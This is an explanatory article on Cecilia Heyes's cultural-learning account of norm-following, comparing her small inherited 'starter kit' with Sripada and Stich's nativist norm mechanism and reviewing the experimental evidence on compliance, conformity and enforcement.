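# The minimal genetic start-up kit in cultural learning accounts of norm-following

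## The claim that a few inherited changes are enough

People everywhere follow norms, which are shared rules about matters such as how to greet a stranger, whom one may marry and what counts as a fair share. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much of this ability humans inherit. Nativists hold that genes supply mechanisms specialised for acquiring and applying norms. Some theorists of cultural learning, the process by which people take over skills and ideas from one another, think that genes supply much less. In their view, human evolution made modest changes to social motivation, attention and general learning capacity, and people develop the rest of the ability by growing up among others. The start-up kit is the set of traits that genes supply and that cultural learning then builds on.

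Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, has made the most detailed case for a modest kit, which she calls a "starter kit". In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) compared her account with the nativist one point by point. She wrote that her aim was to make the two testable against each other, not to show that hers is right. The question also matters for the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could learn the full range of things people learn. If a short list of inherited drives is enough to turn a newborn into a norm-follower, a designer of AGI might hope to install the same list and leave the norms to the machine's upbringing.

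### Norms and normative behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. The law states some of them, such as which side of the road to drive on. Others are impossible to write down, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation or how long to hold a superior's gaze. A ban on needless harm feels moral and seems to apply to everybody, while a rule about who wears which hat clearly belongs to one time and place.

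Heyes thinks that "rule" is a poor starting point for a psychologist. A road sign clearly carries a rule, but it is unclear what would make something in a person's head a rule. A researcher who defines norm psychology, the mental processes behind normative behaviour, as rule processing partly assumes that people carry sentence-like instructions in their heads, which is something the research should find out. Heyes therefore starts from three kinds of behaviour. Compliance is doing what the group approves and avoiding what it forbids. Enforcement is reacting well to people who do what is approved and badly to people who do not. Commentary is saying what people ought and ought not to do.

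A queue contains all three. Someone joins at the back (compliance), others glare at a man who pushes in (enforcement), and one of them tells him he can't do that (commentary). The three depend on each other. If nobody minded pushing in or commented on it, joining at the back would be mere conformity, doing as others happen to do.

Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, her reply to a set of commentaries, accepted that the definition includes some animals. If vervet monkeys who join a new troop take up its food preferences because the residents reward them for eating the usual food or punish them for eating something else, that would be compliance and enforcement, and no monkey would need any idea of a rule. Commentary, however, needs language. An account of the start-up kit has much less to explain if a child can comply and enforce without any notion of what the group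 expects.

### Two mechanisms for norms

Both sides agree that children learn from other people whether cousins may marry and who must wear a hat, but they disagree about which mental mechanisms children use to learn such rules.

Heyes treats the model proposed by the philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012) as the clearest nativist model, and as still representative of the field. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2006, they describe a norm as a rule that holds independently of any law or institution and that people are motivated to follow as an end in itself. They then posit two linked innate mechanisms.

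An acquisition mechanism picks up cues in other people's behaviour that a norm is in force and infers what the norm is. An execution mechanism then stores the norm in what Sripada and Stich call a norm database, detects violations, and produces motives to comply and to punish people who don't. For example, a girl might notice her aunts stiffen when a cousin starts eating before his grandfather. Her acquisition mechanism infers that nobody eats before the eldest. From then on she waits, even when nobody would notice, and she is cross with a brother who doesn't. Nobody had to give her a reason to wait or to be cross, because on this model storing a norm is enough to produce both motives. The process is automatic and people cannot switch it off, though Sripada and Stich allow that acquisition may wind down after adolescence.

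Nativists of this kind need not suppose that any particular norm is innate. On their model, genes build the database and the machinery around it, and society supplies the norms. The model's inventors acknowledge that it is sketchier than its box-and-arrow diagram suggests. They do not know which cues trigger acquisition, though punishment cannot be the only one, since children learn some norms without ever seeing anyone break them. They also do not know whether the database holds sentences or something looser, such as remembered examples.

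### Four lines of evidence, and Heyes's replies

Sripada and Stich collect facts about norms and write that "it is hard to see how" anyone could explain them without innate mechanisms of this kind. Heyes groups these facts under universality, importance, early development and intrinsic motivation. She accepts nearly all of them, but objects that nativists have not explained why any of them is evidence of a specialised inheritance.

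Norms and sanctions appear in every society in the ethnographic record, including isolated groups of hunter-gatherers, and there is no sign that they spread recently from a single source. Their content varies around common themes. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America prize fighting bravado. Nearly every society bans sex within the nuclear family, but brothers and sisters married openly in Roman Egypt. From this pattern, Sripada and Stich infer that people share an innate mechanism but learn the content of their norms locally.

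Heyes answers that human groups face similar problems of cooperation and have similar general-purpose minds, so they may well have arrived at roughly similar solutions. Such convergence would be hard to believe if all societies had exactly the same norms, but nativists agree that they do not. Societies also differ in how much norms matter to them. Researchers class India and Japan as "tight" cultures, with many strict norms, and the Netherlands and Ukraine as "loose" ones. Heyes grants that an innate mechanism could be compatible with that variation. Both accounts predict universality, so it does not favor either one.

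The importance of norms does not show that humans evolved a mechanism for them. Some argue that it does, because norms affect reproduction by governing food, sex, status and the choice of mates, so natural selection would have favoured people who handled them well. But reading and writing are also enormously important in many societies, and nobody supposes that humans evolved a mechanism for those. Heyes adds that even if selection did favour something connected with norms, it might have been a stronger liking for other people's approval rather than a norm mechanism.

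Early development looks like better evidence. Between the ages of three and five, children can tell normative rules from other social rules. Children of three and four reason better about what a rule requires than about similar statements of fact. A study of fairness and cooperation in 15 small-scale societies found that much of the variation among adults was already present in nine-year-olds. A comparison of Hyde Park, Illinois, with Bhubaneswar, India, found most moral differences in place by age seven. Sripada and Stich most emphasize that children get angry at someone who hits a baby, although adults seldom, if ever, tell them that offenders deserve anger. In later experiments, three-year-olds protested when a puppet handled an object differently from an adult they had just watched.

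Heyes replies that the early appearance of norm-following proves little by itself. Evidence that it is innate would have to show a poverty of the stimulus, meaning that a child has the trait before her surroundings could have supplied the information needed to learn it. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this argument about grammar, but Sripada and Stich do not make it about norms. A lack of deliberate teaching would not establish it, because adults reveal their attitudes without meaning to teach. For instance, Western parents reading a picture book with a child mention fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserve help than when explaining why outsiders do. Ethnographers also report plenty of deliberate teaching of sharing and helping, beginning in infancy. Children's surroundings are therefore probably rich in information about norms, but examples of what parents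 say cannot show whether that information is enough for a child with no inherited mechanism specialized for learning norms.

The last line of evidence concerns motives. People tip at roadside restaurants they will never visit again and return lost wallets with the cash inside. Sripada and Stich take this to show that norms motivate people apart from any hope of gain, and they think the best evidence comes from economic games.

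In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, 240 people played in groups of four. Each player received 20 monetary units and could keep them or invest them in a common project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so it cost the investor 0.6 units but brought the group 1.6. If all four invested everything, each finished with 32 units, but if one invested nothing, that player finished with 44 and the others with 24. In one version of the game, the players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from any of them. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after each of the six rounds and kept the players anonymous, so nobody could gain a better-behaved partner or a reputation by punishing. Even so, 84.3 percent of the players punished at least once, and 34.3 percent did so five times or more.

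Heyes lists other possible explanations for this result. The players may have acted as if they would meet the same people again, despite the instructions. They may have carried over a habit from occasions when punishing had benefited them, or they may have learned to punish through the same social learning that teaches people other behaviour. Nativists have not ruled out these explanations, though Heyes does not show that any of them explains the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

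She also doubts that such games resemble real life. Studies in more natural settings find that Western bystanders seldom accept a loss to punish a wrongdoer when no one is watching, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter is always watching. Ethnographers find that people in small-scale societies rarely do so unless they or their kin have suffered serious harm. Her objection applies most strongly to experiments in which mere observers punish. It applies less to Fehr and Gächter's, because their punishers had themselves lost money to the free-riders.

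Heyes accepts that people punish partly for the sake of punishing, but she denies that this motive has to be specific to norms or to humans. Dominant chimpanzees punish others who steal their food, and rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight. People can also learn such motives, since an action that has often brought smiles and attention may become enjoyable in itself.

The replies remove support for the nativist account but do not refute it. Universality, importance, early onset and intrinsic motivation would all be present if humans had inherited a norm database, but they could also be present without that inheritance. Preferring the non-nativist explanation requires some reason to think that a specialised mental mechanism can exist without genes for it.

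### How culture can build a mechanism

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, a summary of her 2018 book, Heyes (2019) uses the example of reading to replace the old division between nature and nurture with three sources of the information that shapes a mind. Nature is information inherited through genes. Nurture is information that a developing creature gets by interacting directly with its surroundings. Culture is information inherited from other people through social interaction. Every trait draws on a mixture, but she thinks researchers can and should separate the contributions of the three sources.

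Her test extends Chomsky's argument that if a child's environment holds too little information to explain a trait (poverty of the stimulus), the missing part must have come through the genes. If the environment holds enough (wealth of the stimulus), the trait may come from nurture or culture. Nurture is the better guess when the trait's development varies with things a child could find out alone or through the simple kinds of social learning common among animals. Culture is the better guess when it varies with features of the environment that reach the child only through distinctively human kinds of learning from others, such as verbal instruction.

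Writing is 5,000 to 6,000 years old, which is too recent for a reading mechanism to have evolved genetically. Practised readers still have one, which they develop as children through a long series of social interactions in which adults demonstrate, instruct, correct and encourage. *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* (Gerrans, 2023), a review of the book, explains that the example matters because general learning builds reading, even though reading has the features that evolutionary psychologists treat as marks of an innate faculty, including specialisation and a distinct neural basis. The genes associated with reading also matter for other abilities. If a society gave up writing, the mechanism would disappear within a few generations, with no change in its members' genes.

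Heyes calls this type of mechanism a cognitive gadget, meaning a distinctively human mental mechanism that is built through social interaction during childhood and shaped by cultural selection. Like natural selection, cultural selection works by variation and selective survival, but its variants pass from person to person through learning. Most writers on cultural evolution apply the idea to beliefs, tools and techniques. Heyes applies it to thinking itself, arguing that culture supplies the mills of the mind as well as the grist. Her 2018 book treats imitation, mindreading (the ability to work out what other people think and feel) and language as gadgets.

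In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes extends her account to norms. She proposes that young children comply with norms and enforce them through automatic, general processes that many animals share, which she calls implicit normativity. Explicit normativity, which is conscious thought about what the group allows and requires, comes later. Children build it from reasoning and mindreading as they talk and deal with other people.

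The analogy with reading shows that culture can build specialised mental machinery, but not that it built the machinery for following norms. Whole societies have lived without reading, but we know of none that has lived without norms. Reading also takes years of organised instruction, whereas small children enforce rules before they start school. Heyes can reasonably reply that norms surround a child from birth in a way that print does not, but her argument then depends more on the child's surroundings and on whatever the child brings to them.

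### The contents of the kit

Heyes said in an interview with IAST, the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, that human and chimpanzee babies have very similar minds at birth. On her view, genetic evolution made a few adjustments in humans. She has listed them at least three times, in her 2018 book, the 2019 précis and the 2023 article on norms. *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology* (Nichols, Moll and Mackey, 2019) summarises the book chapter by chapter.

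| | Book, 2018 | Précis, 2019 | Article, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and motivation | More social tolerance and social motivation, including enjoyment of events that respond to one's own actions | Less aggression toward other humans; a stronger tendency to seek and value social rewards | Greater sensitivity to social rewards |
| Attention | A preference for human faces and voices | Inborn preferences for faces and voices | Biases to attend to faces and voices |
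| General cognition | Powerful general processors for associative learning, memory and storage | Expanded associative learning and executive functions | Expanded general capacities to learn and remember |

Social tolerance is a low readiness to attack or provoke other members of the species. It allows a child to learn from many adults, whereas a less tolerant ape would learn chiefly from its mother. Social motivation is the tendency to seek and value rewards that come from other people, such as attention and smiles. Associative learning is learning which events occur together and which actions bring reward. Researchers have found it in every animal group where they have looked for it, and Heyes thinks humans probably inherit a capacity to form associations faster than other apes do, learn more of them at once, and tie them more readily to particular contexts. Executive functions are the abilities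 to hold back an impulse, keep information in mind and switch between tasks.

The wording varies slightly across the three versions. The 2023 list includes memory but omits executive control, and that article mentions social tolerance only near the end, as an example of what genetic selection has adjusted. Nothing suggests that the underlying view changed. All three versions give the direction of each inherited change, such as an increase in a trait or a bias toward something, but not its size.

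The start-up kit does not include faculties for imitation, mindreading or language, all of which other theorists have counted as part of human nature. It also includes no disposition to look for rules and no motive to follow them.

Heyes calls the changes in her kit "Small Ordinary", meaning simple adjustments of degree to traits that other animals also have, and the nativist's mechanisms "Big Special", meaning complex, uniquely human, and dedicated to one kind of input. People learn very readily to fear snakes, for example. Heyes reads the evidence as showing that they inherit a tendency for snakes to catch the eye, rather than the special process for learning about such dangers that many psychologists have inferred. On this reading, snakes get privileged access to learning, but the learning itself runs by the same computation as learning about flowers, and the fear fades at the same rate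 when nothing bad follows. She compares such changes to work on a computer's scanner and printer connections that leaves the processor alone. The comparison fits her own kit imperfectly, since the third row of the table gives humans a better processor, though still one of the old type.

### Small, general and sufficient

Three claims run together in this position, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

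The claim that the kit is small refers to the genetic differences between humans and their evolutionary relatives. Heyes describes the whole genetic starter kit for human cognition as "extensive" and only the human additions as few and slight. An infant also inherits everything a chimpanzee inherits for perception, memory, emotion and learning, so the short list of additions leaves out much of what genes contribute.

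On this account, the effects of the inherited traits are not specific to norms. A baby who likes faces and wants smiles will learn more from people about everything, including food, grammar and norms. Heyes has made clear that her claim is about computations. Learning from people and learning from objects could follow the same steps even if they take place in partly different areas of the brain.

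Whether the inherited kit is small is a separate question from whether it is specific to norms. Some developmental psychologists argue that humans inherit a rich and uniquely human capacity for sharing goals and attention, which serves norms among many other things. That kit would be general but large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposed memory bias that makes information about norms easier to recall than other information about behaviour. This would be a slight adjustment to an ordinary faculty, but one specific to norms. So evidence that general learning contributes to norm-following would not show that the kit is small. Even if humans differ only slightly from chimpanzees at birth, some of those differences could be specific to norms.

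The claim that the kit suffices is the boldest of the three. It assumes that the child grows up among people who already follow norms, enforce them and comment on them. Even then, the kit could be as small and general as Heyes says and still not be enough. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) argue roughly this in their commentary on her article. They agree with many of her criticisms of rich nativism but deny that those criticisms justify an account as lean as hers. Gerrans, who admires the book, notes that anyone impressed by arguments from the poverty of the stimulus will still want to know how an infant gets from a few social biases to the full set of human abilities without some inherited template to organise what she hears and sees.

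Whether the start-up kit is enough also depends on the kind of normative behaviour. Early compliance and enforcement need the least, because on Heyes's definitions a child can manage both without representing a rule or anyone's expectations. Commentary needs language, and explicit thought about what is required draws on mindreading. Heyes regards language and mindreading as gadgets too, so for adult norm-following the kit has to be enough for a child to acquire them first. Anyone who doubts that general learning can produce grammar has the same reason to doubt that it can produce an adult's sense of what one ought to do. The case for the kit is therefore easiest to make and test with very young children, who share toys and scold puppets before they can say much about why.

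## How general learning could produce compliance and enforcement

Heyes holds that implicit processes alone produce compliance and enforcement in early childhood. Explicit processes are slower, take effort, and use concepts and rules that a person can put into words. They gain influence in middle childhood, when they support commentary and begin to regulate implicit processes. She does not commit to a particular mathematical description of implicit learning, and requires only that it serve many functions in many species.

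### Learning to comply

A young child first has to learn which movements belong together. Handing over a biscuit and pushing a toy across the floor look different, yet adults call both giving. On Heyes's account, a child forms this category the same way she forms the category of reaching. She also learns that reaching tends to bring toys and giving tends to bring hugs. She learns to do both because both bring rewards, and she has no special label for giving, the one adults care about.

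Heyes's fullest example is a child in Victorian society who learns to stand whenever an adult enters the room. Perhaps a nurse pulls her to her feet the first few times. The adult smiles and pays attention to her, and she becomes a little more likely to stand the next time. A standard learning rule makes this step exact. Let V be the reward the child has come to expect from standing when an adult enters, r the reward she actually gets, and a her learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each occasion,

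V becomes V + a(r − V).

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what she got and what she expected. Suppose V starts at 0, a smile counts as r = 1, and a = 0.2. The first smile raises V to 0.2, the second to 0.36, and ten smiles bring it to about 0.89. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in such a child. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) fitted the same rule to adults' gambling choices and estimated learning rates of about 0.05. At that rate, ten smiles would bring V only to 0.40.

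Approval suits this kind of learning because it comes at once. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* compares learning from approval with learning from the natural results of one's actions. A farmer whose crop fails next year cannot easily tell whether the seed, the weather or his technique was to blame, but a knowledgeable neighbour can frown at the technique while he is using it. A child who tests mushrooms by eating them may die, but a scolding can teach the same lesson safely. The argument depends on teacher and learner having roughly the same interests, which is plausible for a parent and child.

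A child can also learn when to give by seeing another child hand over a toy and get a hug. Heyes explains this by conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral event becomes rewarding because it has repeatedly preceded a reward. If a child has often eaten while others ate, the sight of someone eating becomes pleasant. Similarly, seeing another child get a hug can work as a weak version of getting one herself. Rats and birds learn by observation too. The observer doesn't have to work out what anyone is thinking. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, used simulations to show how simple social cues can pass on flexible knowledge of an environment without this step.

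*Is Morality a Gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) describes an older experiment in which people played a game where they saw someone smile while they themselves were grimacing, or the reverse. After only 16 such occasions, recordings from their face muscles showed that they had become more likely than other people to grimace at a smile and to smile at a grimace. Learning can therefore quickly change an adult's response to a face, which suggests how far experience can shape people's reactions to one another's feelings. The experiment does not show whether newborns begin with some response to faces.

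### Learning whom to copy

A child who learns by watching sees people doing different things and must choose which to copy. Researchers have catalogued at least 26 "social learning strategies", such as copying the majority or copying whoever succeeds. Many theorists treat these as built-in rules of thumb. If they are right, the start-up kit must contain more than Heyes lists.

Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, tested whether people could instead learn such strategies through reward. In their model, a learner gives a weight to each feature of an option, such as its colour or the share of other people who chose it, and adds up the weighted features to judge how good the option is. After seeing the outcome, she updates all the weights using a version of the rule above. If following the crowd has led to rewards,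 the feature "many others chose this" gains a positive weight, which she then applies to new choices.

Their six experiments had 1,941 participants. In the first, 285 people chose repeatedly between two coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. The majority's choice was usually better in one group, and the minority's was usually better in the other. Everyone then faced two new colours with equal chances of reward. On the first of these trials, 92 percent of the people who had learned that the majority was usually right followed it, compared with 30 percent of those who had learned the opposite. In a version with four options, the figures were 73 and 14 percent. This learning also carried over, more weakly, to a task in which people estimated how many items were on a screen and could revise the estimate after seeing someone else's. The median score for social influence was 0.36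 in the group that had learned to trust the majority and 0.27 in the other.

The last experiment tested whether people learn about social and non-social features by the same process. When two cues predict the same reward, people usually learn less about each than they would if it appeared alone. The 309 participants learned about one pair of colours with no social information and about another pair while also seeing which colour others chose. Later they preferred the good colour from the first pair to an equally good one from the second. Seeing other people's choices had reduced how much they learned about the colour, as expected if a single process handles both kinds of feature.

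These results strongly support general learning, but they concern choices made for money by adults with a lifetime of social experience. If the participants had started with no preference and learned equally well in both groups, the second figure should have been about 8 percent to match the first figure of 92, but it was 30. They probably already leaned toward the majority, which the model allows for with a starting weight. The experiments cannot show whether that leaning came from upbringing or genes. A reviewer quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* raised the same problem, objecting that children seem to copy others before they have been rewarded for it, and that the rewards of imitation often come late.

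Social approval might fill part of the gap. In *Reward is enough for social learning*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) point out that people may win approval for listening to their elders even when the elders give poor advice. They suggest this could be central to how people learn norms, but leave it to future models. The time needed for learning also matters, because a strategy that took thousands of trials to learn would come too late to explain a toddler's behaviour. Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) note that earlier work had left the timescale open, and they use simulated reward learners to study it.

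### Whether agreement is a reward in itself

Children are not rewarded with a smile every time they do what others do, so general learning could more easily produce compliance if agreeing with a group were itself rewarding. Heyes cites brain studies that seem to show this. Adults in these studies judge faces or pieces of music one at a time and learn after each judgement whether other people agreed. Agreement activates the brain's reward system, as food or money does, and disagreement activates areas that process punishment. Another study found that people use the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms to learn which option a group prefers and which of two boxes earns points.

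Mauter and Liljeholm dispute this interpretation. Much of the argument for it relies on the ventral striatum, a brain area that also responds to new and unpleasant things and becomes more active when people imitate simple movements. In 2021, Levorsen and colleagues looked for a signal shared by social and ordinary rewards and did not find one.

Mauter and Liljeholm then ran two experiments with 359 participants in total. People played online in groups of three, choosing between abstract shapes for money. After each choice, they saw what both shapes had paid and what the other two players had picked. Both shapes drew their payoffs from the same pool, so the other players had no useful information. Each kind of result, such as winning while everyone agreed, had its own background colour. If agreement is rewarding, people should come to like the colours that accompany it, because things present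 during a reward normally become rewarding themselves.

People conformed. In the first experiment, they were more likely to stay with a losing shape if both other players had also chosen it than if neither had. But they did not come to prefer the colours associated with agreement. When they played for themselves, they came to rate the colours associated with winning as more pleasant than those associated with losing. A model in which players copied one another fitted their choices better than one in which agreement was a reward. Playing for charity made no clear difference to their choices. In the second experiment, people preferred the colours associated with winning only when both other players had disagreed with them, a result that fits neither model neatly.

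The experiments weaken the argument from brain scans but do not undermine Heyes's main claim about compliance, because the game offered no smiles, hugs or attention. They suggest that people conform for reasons other than present reward. Under Schultner and colleagues' model, players should gradually stop copying when other people's choices predict nothing. Heyes could say that the players arrived with a strong tendency to copy because copying had been rewarded throughout their lives. An inherited tendency to copy would also explain the result, but her start-up kit does not include one.

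### When the rewards stop

Suppose the child who stands for adults moves to a house where nobody notices whether she stands. Now r = 0, and each occasion reduces V by a fifth. After ten unrewarded occasions, V has fallen from 0.89 to about 0.10, so the same rule that taught her the norm in ten visits has almost erased it. Psychologists call this extinction, and norms often seem to resist it. For instance, people keep tipping in restaurants where nobody knows them.

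Heyes's simplest explanation for compliance is habit. A child who has stood up often enough when an adult arrives will do it automatically, and would find it hard to stop even if told to. The habit depends on how often she has stood in that setting, so she doesn't need to gain anything by standing now. Habit explains frequent, uniform acts well, but it is a poor explanation for returning a lost wallet, which most people have had little chance to practise, or for sharing fairly when the thing to share is new.

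Heyes also thinks that the child comes to enjoy standing. The bodily feeling of rising has repeatedly come just before smiles, so by conditioned reinforcement it becomes rewarding whenever an adult enters. She then stands because she enjoys it, which Heyes counts as intrinsic motivation. Yet a learned reward also fades when nothing follows it, so this enjoyment slows the loss of standing but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the feeling, too, has reached a value of 0.89, and that it replaces the missing smile as the reward but loses a fifth of its value each time. V for standing is then about 0.34 after ten visits, instead of 0.10, and 0.06 after twenty.

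Occasional reward sustains compliance better. If one visitor in four still smiles, V hovers around 0.25 and never settles at zero. Whether the child keeps standing then depends on how much she wants to stay in her chair. Punishment can have an even longer effect. A child whom adults used to scold for staying seated, and who now always stands, never finds out that the scolding has ended, so her low opinion of staying seated doesn't change. A few unpunished lapses would start to change it.

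Guilt and shame could make her compliance entirely independent of visitors. According to Heyes, children at first have only feelings that are good or bad, strong or weak. As explicit thought develops, they learn from other people to interpret some of the bad feelings as guilt or shame, which then act as internal punishment. If she feels guilty only because she was scolded in the past, the guilt should fade by the same rule. It could last much longer if it depends on her belief that people expect her to stand, because a belief can survive many occasions without reward. But a toddler who has no idea of other people's expectations cannot feel that kind of guilt, and the account still has to explain why failing to meet an expectation feels bad.

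Heyes accepts that implicit norm-following is open to change. Her model has no counterpart to Sripada and Stich's norm database, which keeps norms safe once they are stored. Habit and enjoyment slow change somewhat, but any new experience can alter what a person has learned. Researchers could test this by teaching young children a new norm, ceasing to reward it, and measuring how fast compliance disappears.

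Research on institutions offers a related test. People who have been exposed to institutions that effectively punish stinginess, whether in the laboratory or in ordinary life, give more in economic games but do not become more likely to punish players who fail to give. Heyes thinks reinforcement learning would produce this narrow effect. But on Sripada and Stich's model, storing a norm should create the motives to comply and to punish together. A nativist could reply that these people had picked up a habit of giving without storing a norm.

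### Enforcing what is familiar

On Heyes's account, early enforcement needs even less than early compliance. People and other animals tend to like things they have encountered before, even if those things brought no reward, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Unexpected events cause arousal that is usually unpleasant. Behaviour that a group approves of is mostly common in that group, so a child feels at ease when she sees it and is friendly to the person doing it. When she sees unusual behaviour, she feels uneasy and is less friendly.

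Suppose that the Victorian child's little brother stays in his chair when their grandmother comes in. His sister is unsettled and snaps at him. This punishes him even if she neither thinks he has broken a rule nor wants to change his behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement can then make her reactions purposeful, as she discovers that "Stop!" makes people stop, and perhaps that her grandmother smiles when she says it. Heyes explains young children's protests at puppets in the same way.

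Some evidence supports parts of this chain. People put in a good mood by unrelated videos donate more and punish less than people in an angry mood. Humans and many other animals become more aggressive when they are in pain, under stress or too hot. These findings show that feeling bad makes people hostile, but not that unfamiliar behaviour makes a child feel bad enough to punish someone for it.

#### Treating the common as right

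Better evidence comes from studies in which people treat what is common as what is right. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) introduced children aged 4 to 13 to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things differently, such as listening to different kinds of music. When shown a Hibble who listened to the Glerks' music, children disapproved and explained why in terms of rules, saying for example "that's not allowed". In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, Roberts called disapproval their "immediate judgment". *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the tendency in mainland China too, with some differences.

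Adults do something similar. In a survey of 30 European countries, people who thought a questionable act, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was more common also tended to find it more justifiable. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, tested for a causal effect. In six studies with 2,671 participants, they told people how common or uncommon a behaviour was, and this changed what people thought others approved of and what they themselves thought was moral.

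In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2016) studied what people mean when they call something normal. In one of their examples, reported by NeuroLogica Blog (2017), people put the average time spent watching television at 4 hours a day and the ideal at 2.5, but the "normal" amount at 3. They also invented a hunting tool called a stagnar and showed people examples of different lengths, with a note on how well each one worked. People's idea of a normal stagnar depended on both the lengths they had seen and which lengths were good for hunting.

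Heyes argues that these findings count against Sripada and Stich. If a dedicated mechanism learned only from signs of approval and disapproval, how common a behavior is should not affect people's sense of whether it is right. This argument has limited force, because the nativists have never settled which cues their mechanism uses and could add frequency. Heyes has more direct evidence that the tendency is general, since children and adults also disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species, even though animals have no norms to break.

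The mere exposure effect explains the Hibble studies less well than it first seems to. The children had just heard about the Glerks' music, so it was not strange to them, only unexpected from a Hibble. To react as they did, they had to keep track of who belonged to which group and what each group did. General learning can do that if group membership counts as part of the setting, but this tracking involves more than a liking for familiar things.

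#### Common harm and rare kindness

If everyone on a playground mocks a boy who stammers, familiarity should make a child comfortable with the mocking and uneasy about a classmate who refuses to join in. Heyes accepts this implication. She writes that people will, through implicit processes alone, follow and enforce anything that is common and has turned out well for them, whether or not it harms others.

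People are like this to some extent. In Gulf News' *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe warned that as a president's once outlandish conduct becomes frequent, people will come to see it as more normal and therefore less bad. *Children adjust behavior to reflect local norms* tested whether children aged nine to eleven learn both antisocial and kind norms by watching those around them, and then apply them when their own interests conflict with the group's.

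In the model, a child who has often been upset when others were upset will find the boy's distress unpleasant to watch, which counteracts the effect of familiarity. Yet if 16 occasions can turn a sympathetic grimace into a smile, experience on a playground could presumably weaken this reaction. Implicit processes also cannot produce the thought that the whole group is wrong, which many people do have about common practices. People in the television study showed a mild version of it when they named an ideal well below what they took to be the average. Heyes attributes such judgements to explicit thought.

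Suppose a new pupil gives half her lunch to a stranger, which nobody at the school ever does. Because the act is unfamiliar, the model predicts that onlookers will feel uneasy. But they may also share some of the stranger's pleasure at getting food, so learned reward could outweigh the unease. Heyes does not say how strong each influence is, so the model fits either approval or disapproval. Until someone measures both influences, this case cannot count for or against the model.

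*The role of competitive and cooperative norms* gives some reason to doubt that children's unease at unusual behavior usually outweighs their moral judgment of it. According to the paper, learning that a competitive group may dislike a cooperative member is a developmental challenge, because children have to coordinate the group's norms with moral ones. If every departure from custom made children uneasy in the same way, they should find such dislike easy to understand.

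Heyes's definition of enforcement depends on what the group approves, and rare kindness shows a limit of that definition. If adults praise a girl for an unusually kind act but a classmate shuns her for being odd, the classmate is not enforcing a norm, even though the same mental process produces enforcement elsewhere. A preference for familiar behaviour leads to enforcement only where approved behaviour is also common.

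#### Paying to punish

People can punish with just a sour look, but they sometimes give up their own resources to do it. The players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment did, and so do children from the age of six when they see someone else divide things unequally between others. Adults in the laboratory will do so even when they believe that the offender will never know about the punishment. Such a punishment cannot teach the offender anything, so the punishers must want something other than to improve the offender's future behaviour.

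Hidden punishment is equally consistent with Heyes's view that enforcers react to an unpleasant surprise without intending to change anyone's behavior and with an inherited motive to punish violators. To support her view, Heyes points out that wasps, mole rats and fairy wrens also attack members of their species that fail to cooperate, though nobody knows how much the attackers lose by doing this.

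In daily life, bystanders seldom accept a loss to punish someone, so most enforcement consists of looks, remarks and avoidance. Familiarity can plausibly explain much of this. It is a weaker explanation for why a player in an economic game would give up money to punish an unfamiliar act, and selfishness soon becomes familiar in repeated games. Anger at one's own losses seems to explain punishment in these games better, and it too can be a general reaction that people share with other animals.

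### Grasping what others expect

Explicit normativity begins when children represent what people expect as well as what people do. The girl who stands when her grandmother comes in now understands that her grandmother's smile depends on an expectation, and that other adults will share it. She may think of this expectation as something in her grandmother's mind or as a rule that belongs to the situation: children stand when grown-ups come in.

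Societies seem to rely on these two ways of thinking to different degrees. On Nguna Island in Vanuatu, 38 percent of children aged 12 to 14 failed a test of whether they understood that someone else could hold a false belief. Children in the United States usually pass it at four or five. Japanese children taking the same test are more likely than European and North American children to explain their answers by rules and circumstances. Heyes takes such differences as a sign that culture shapes the explicit processes themselves, as well as the norms people think about.

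Commentary from adults and other children is her main candidate for what builds these processes. She cites several findings:

- Children use more words such as "must" and "should" when their parents do.
- Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but can find it if they explain the story to an adult.
- Among 10- to 15-year-olds, moral reasoning develops further when parents and friends ask for the child's opinion and check that they have understood it.
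- From age 5 to 86, scores on tests of moral reasoning rise with years of formal education.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Parents who talk a lot about right and wrong also pass on their genes, and people who reason well may stay in education longer. The story experiment avoids this problem, but finding the moral of a story is only a small part of normative thought. Heyes herself calls for genetic studies that record children's experiences as carefully as their genes.

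In her view, implicit learning prepares children to understand expectations. A child who already shares, and who feels uneasy when she does not, can use the idea of an expectation to explain her own behavior and feelings. With practice, a rule that once took conscious thought can also become an intuition, such as the sense that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A fast, norm-specific reaction in an adult may therefore have come from years of practice, so it is poor evidence of an inherited mechanism.

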